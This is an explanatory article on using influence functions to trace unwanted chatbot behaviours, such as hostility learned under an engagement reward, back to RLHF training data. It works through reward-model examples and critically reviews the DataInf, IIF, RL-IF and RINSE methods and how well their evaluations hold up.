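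The gradient ∇L(z) describes how the loss on training example z changes with the weights. The Hessian H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss, and it measures how steeply that loss rises as the weights move. Multiplying ∇L(z) by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the weights, which is small in directions where the training loss rises steeply. The gradient ∇L(z′) then converts that change into a change in the loss on test example z′. A training example can have a large gradient and almost no influence, either because the loss on other examples keeps the change in the weights small or because that change doesn't affect the test loss.

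In a simple example, a reward model has a single weight, w, and gives a reply the score w × h, where h is the reply's hostility. Its loss is half the squared difference between the score and the label. The two training examples are a mildly hostile reply (h = 1) that kept the user talking, labelled 1, and a very hostile reply (h = 2) that made the user leave, labelled 0.

The average loss is lowest at w = 0.2. There, the gradients are 1 × (0.2 − 1) = −0.8 for the mild reply and 2 × (0.4 − 0) = 0.8 for the very hostile one, and H is (1² + 2²)/2 = 2.5. The developer wants to know what determines the score of a new, mildly hostile reply, so that score can replace the test loss. The score equals w, so its gradient is 1. The influence of the first example is then −1 × (1/2.5) × (−0.8) = 0.32. Each example has half the weight in the average, so the predicted effect of deleting one is minus half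 its influence.

| Deleted example | Influence on the score | Predicted change | Actual change after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly hostile reply, user stayed | +0.32 | −0.16 | −0.20 |
| Very hostile reply, user left | −0.32 | +0.16 | +0.80 |

The estimates have the right sign, but one is only a fifth of the correct value. The very hostile reply supplied 80% of the curvature in H, so deleting it let the weight move much further. The influence function does not account for this because it uses the curvature of the full dataset. In a dataset of 100,000 examples, deleting one usually changes the curvature very little, so the estimate is much better. The problem returns if a developer deletes thousands of examples at once, as they would want to do to remove a side effect.

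### Tracing behaviour through the reward model

A reward model with six billion parameters has a Hessian with 3.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, far too many to store. Li and colleagues used an approximation called DataInf, which treats each layer separately and replaces the inverse of an average with an average of inverses. This reduces the calculation to products of gradients. The approximation can become much less accurate as the number of parameters in a layer grows, so they first compressed the changes that fine-tuning made to each layer into a much smaller set of numbers.

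The researchers computed the influence of Anthropic's roughly 100,000 comparisons separately for each stage of training. For SFT and DPO, they could use the loss used to train the chatbot. PPO has no fixed dataset to which the influence formula could apply, because the policy generates new responses during training. They therefore examined the reward model, which was trained on a fixed set of comparisons and determines the rewards that PPO maximises.

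To trace a change in stereotyping, for example, they would take the chatbot's answers to the same test prompt from before and after PPO and treat them as a new comparison for the reward model. The influence function then estimates how each original comparison affected the reward model's loss on the new one. An original comparison may have contributed to the change if it pushed the reward model towards favouring that kind of change.

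The team summarised the results for each stage and each kind of behaviour in a contribution score,

C = −(1/n) Σᵢ I(zᵢ) / maxⱼ |I(zⱼ)|,

where I(zᵢ) is the influence of training example zᵢ on the whole test set. Dividing by the largest influence keeps the score between −1 and 1, but it also removes information about size. If every example in one stage had ten times as much influence as in another, the two stages would still have the same score. Contribution scores therefore can't show whether SFT or PPO was responsible for more of a change. Testing the model after each stage, as Li and colleagues also did, answers that question much more directly.

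A low average contribution score is also ambiguous. In the SFT stage of the largest Pythia model, the average contribution to the change in truthfulness was only 0.021 because a few examples had far more influence than the rest. The average would be similar if many examples had influence but in opposite directions.

Rankings of individual examples are more useful. The researchers picked out comparisons that seemed likely to make a model less trustworthy and found that the estimated contributions mostly matched their expectations. They suggest that developers could use such rankings to remove harmful data, but they did not remove the highest-ranked examples and retrain, so they did not establish that those examples caused the changes. Agreement with intuition is also a weak test, because the method is meant to find causes that people would miss.

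The method also relies on assumptions that large models do not satisfy. Li and colleagues justify it by noting that their loss functions are convex, so they have no separate local minima. The preference loss is convex in the reward model's scores, but not in the weights of a neural network. Even a perfect account of the reward model would leave out much of what affects PPO, including the prompts, the KL penalty and the starting policy.

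### When the chatbot writes its own training data

During PPO, each response changes the chatbot's weights, which in turn changes the responses it writes next. An influence function misses this second effect if it treats the later responses as fixed data. Researchers cannot simply differentiate through the sampling step, because the chatbot chooses each word randomly.

Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Snapshot of Influence*, avoided the problem by studying one round at a time. Within a round, the policy has already written its responses, so the data are fixed. The influence of record zᵢ on a target f is approximately

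Iᵢ = ∇f(θ) · ∇J(θ, zᵢ),

where θ stands for the policy's weights and J is the PPO objective. The product is positive if training on the record also raises f. The target can be the log-probability of a particular action, which would let a developer find out which responses made a specific insult more likely. It can also be a stand-in for the expected reward, in which case records with negative influence are holding the training back.

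The researchers first tried this in simple games. In one, an agent must cross a frozen lake without falling through a hole. The most harmful records usually had badly wrong advantages, with good moves marked as worse than expected and bad moves as better. A chatbot could therefore pick up a bad habit from errors in PPO's own estimates, even if the engagement labels and the reward model were sound. Retraining with the same reward and a better value function would test this.

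Iterative influence-based filtering (IIF) removes harmful records in every round before updating the policy. In the games, it needed 20–67% fewer rounds to match ordinary PPO. Removing a similar number of records at random made training worse than usual, so the benefit came from which records were removed.

The language-model experiment used GPT-Neo 2.7B and the detoxification task from Hugging Face's tutorial, in which a classifier supplies the reward. The filter removed about half of the 256 responses in each round. Each round took about half as long as with ordinary PPO, and training needed only a third as many rounds to match ordinary PPO's results. It also ended with a higher reward.

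Removing the records identified by the method changed the result in the predicted direction, a test Li and colleagues did not run. But toxicity was the target of this training, not a side effect, so the filter removed responses that slowed the model's progress towards its developers' chosen goal rather than responses that had taught it something unwanted.

The choice of classifier also weakens the evidence that the model became less toxic. To check that the model had not just learned to score well on the classifier used as the reward, the team sensibly scored its responses to new prompts with a different one. But this second classifier was built to detect hate speech in Danish, and the prompts were in English. Although it may recognise some English insults, a drop in its scores is poor evidence that English readers would find the responses less toxic.

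Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores have no clear counterfactual meaning. A score describes the immediate effect of one record on one update, and adding up the scores does not reliably predict the effect of removing many records. In the games, removing every record with a negative score was often worse than removing only some of them.

### Following an example through later rounds

Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, a paper from October by a group that includes some of the same researchers, estimate the effect that one record still has after several more rounds of training. They start from a version of the retraining test. For a record z and a target f, the true effect of removing z is

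f(final policy trained without z) − f(final policy),

where the retrained policy also writes its own new responses in later rounds. This is the comparison that Hu and colleagues' method lacked. Calculating it exactly would require repeating the training for every record, so the researchers approximate it by following a small change in the weights.

Let Δ be the difference that a slight reduction in z's weight has made to the policy's weights so far, and Δ₀ the difference at the start of the current round. Each later update changes it according to

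new Δ = A Δ + B Δ₀.

The matrix A describes how later training strengthens or weakens the original difference, which the team calls the optimisation effect. B describes the sampling effect, which arises because a different policy generates different responses. B is zero in the round where z appears because the responses already exist.

B could matter for side effects because a habit that leads the chatbot to write more examples of that habit could outlast the responses that started it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the policy has a single weight and is updated once per round. If A is 0.9 and B is zero, 12% of the original difference remains after 20 rounds. If B is 0.05, the factor becomes 0.95 and 36% remains. If B is 0.12, the factor is 1.02 and the difference grows by almost half.

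Whether a training record appears helpful or harmful can depend on how many later updates are considered. In a game about landing a spacecraft, some actions that steadied the craft appeared harmful when the researchers considered only the next update, but helped in the long run. Considering only the next update also tended to overrate actions taken late in a game.

Liu and colleagues checked their estimates by retraining. In two simulated robotics tasks, they removed 100 random subsets of 4,096 records, retrained the policy 32 times without each subset, and compared the actual effects with the predicted ones. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions ranked the subsets perfectly.

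| Method | Four-legged robot (Ant) | Running robot (HalfCheetah) |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.03 | −0.06 |
| One-round gradient method | 0.06 | 0.14 |
| RL-IF without the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| RL-IF with the sampling effect | 0.19 | 0.22 |

RL-IF did better than the simpler method, but a correlation of about 0.2 is low. A developer who relied on RL-IF to choose between two sets of suspicious records would often choose the wrong one. The test also covered only two rounds of training, while a chatbot may go through hundreds.

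Including the sampling effect made no visible difference in these tasks. It seemed to help in the frozen-lake game, where the team tested the removal of individual records. Correlation with the real effects was 0.69 when the sampling effect was included, 0.46 when it was left out, and 0.54 for the one-round method. The 0.46 and 0.54 figures have standard errors of about 0.16, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain. The researchers say the sampling effect will not necessarily be small in other settings. An engagement reward for a chatbot could be one such setting, since small changes in tone may alter everything the chatbot writes next.

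RINSE is a filter built on the version without the sampling effect. It trains the policy for up to five rounds, estimates which records did the most harm during those rounds, removes them, and retrains from the starting point. With GPT-Neo 2.7B and a toxicity reward, RINSE reached ordinary PPO's lowest test toxicity more than three times as fast as PPO itself and more than twice as fast as IIF.

This training also aimed to reduce toxicity, and the test again used a Danish classifier. The researchers ruled out one trivial explanation, that the model had become less toxic by writing repetitive nonsense. At equal toxicity, the filtered model's text was at least as fluent and more varied.

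Neither team has used its method to explain an unwanted change under an engagement reward. A developer could do so by choosing a set of hostile replies as the target, finding the training responses that most increased the likelihood of such replies, and repeating the training without those responses. As a control, the developer could train a second copy of the model with the same number of responses removed at random. The extra computing time looks manageable, since each step of RINSE took only about 1.5 times as long as a step of ordinary PPO in the language-model experiment.

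Deleting those responses might not fix the problem, however. If the reward model still gave hostile replies high scores, PPO would reinforce the next one the policy wrote, and the hostility could return within a few rounds. To find the original cause, the developer would also have to trace the high scores back to the users' hearts, votes or replies. Li and colleagues' method covers the step from labels to the reward model, and RL-IF covers the step from responses to the final policy. Researchers do not seem to have combined the two methods and then retrained a chatbot without the labels they identified.
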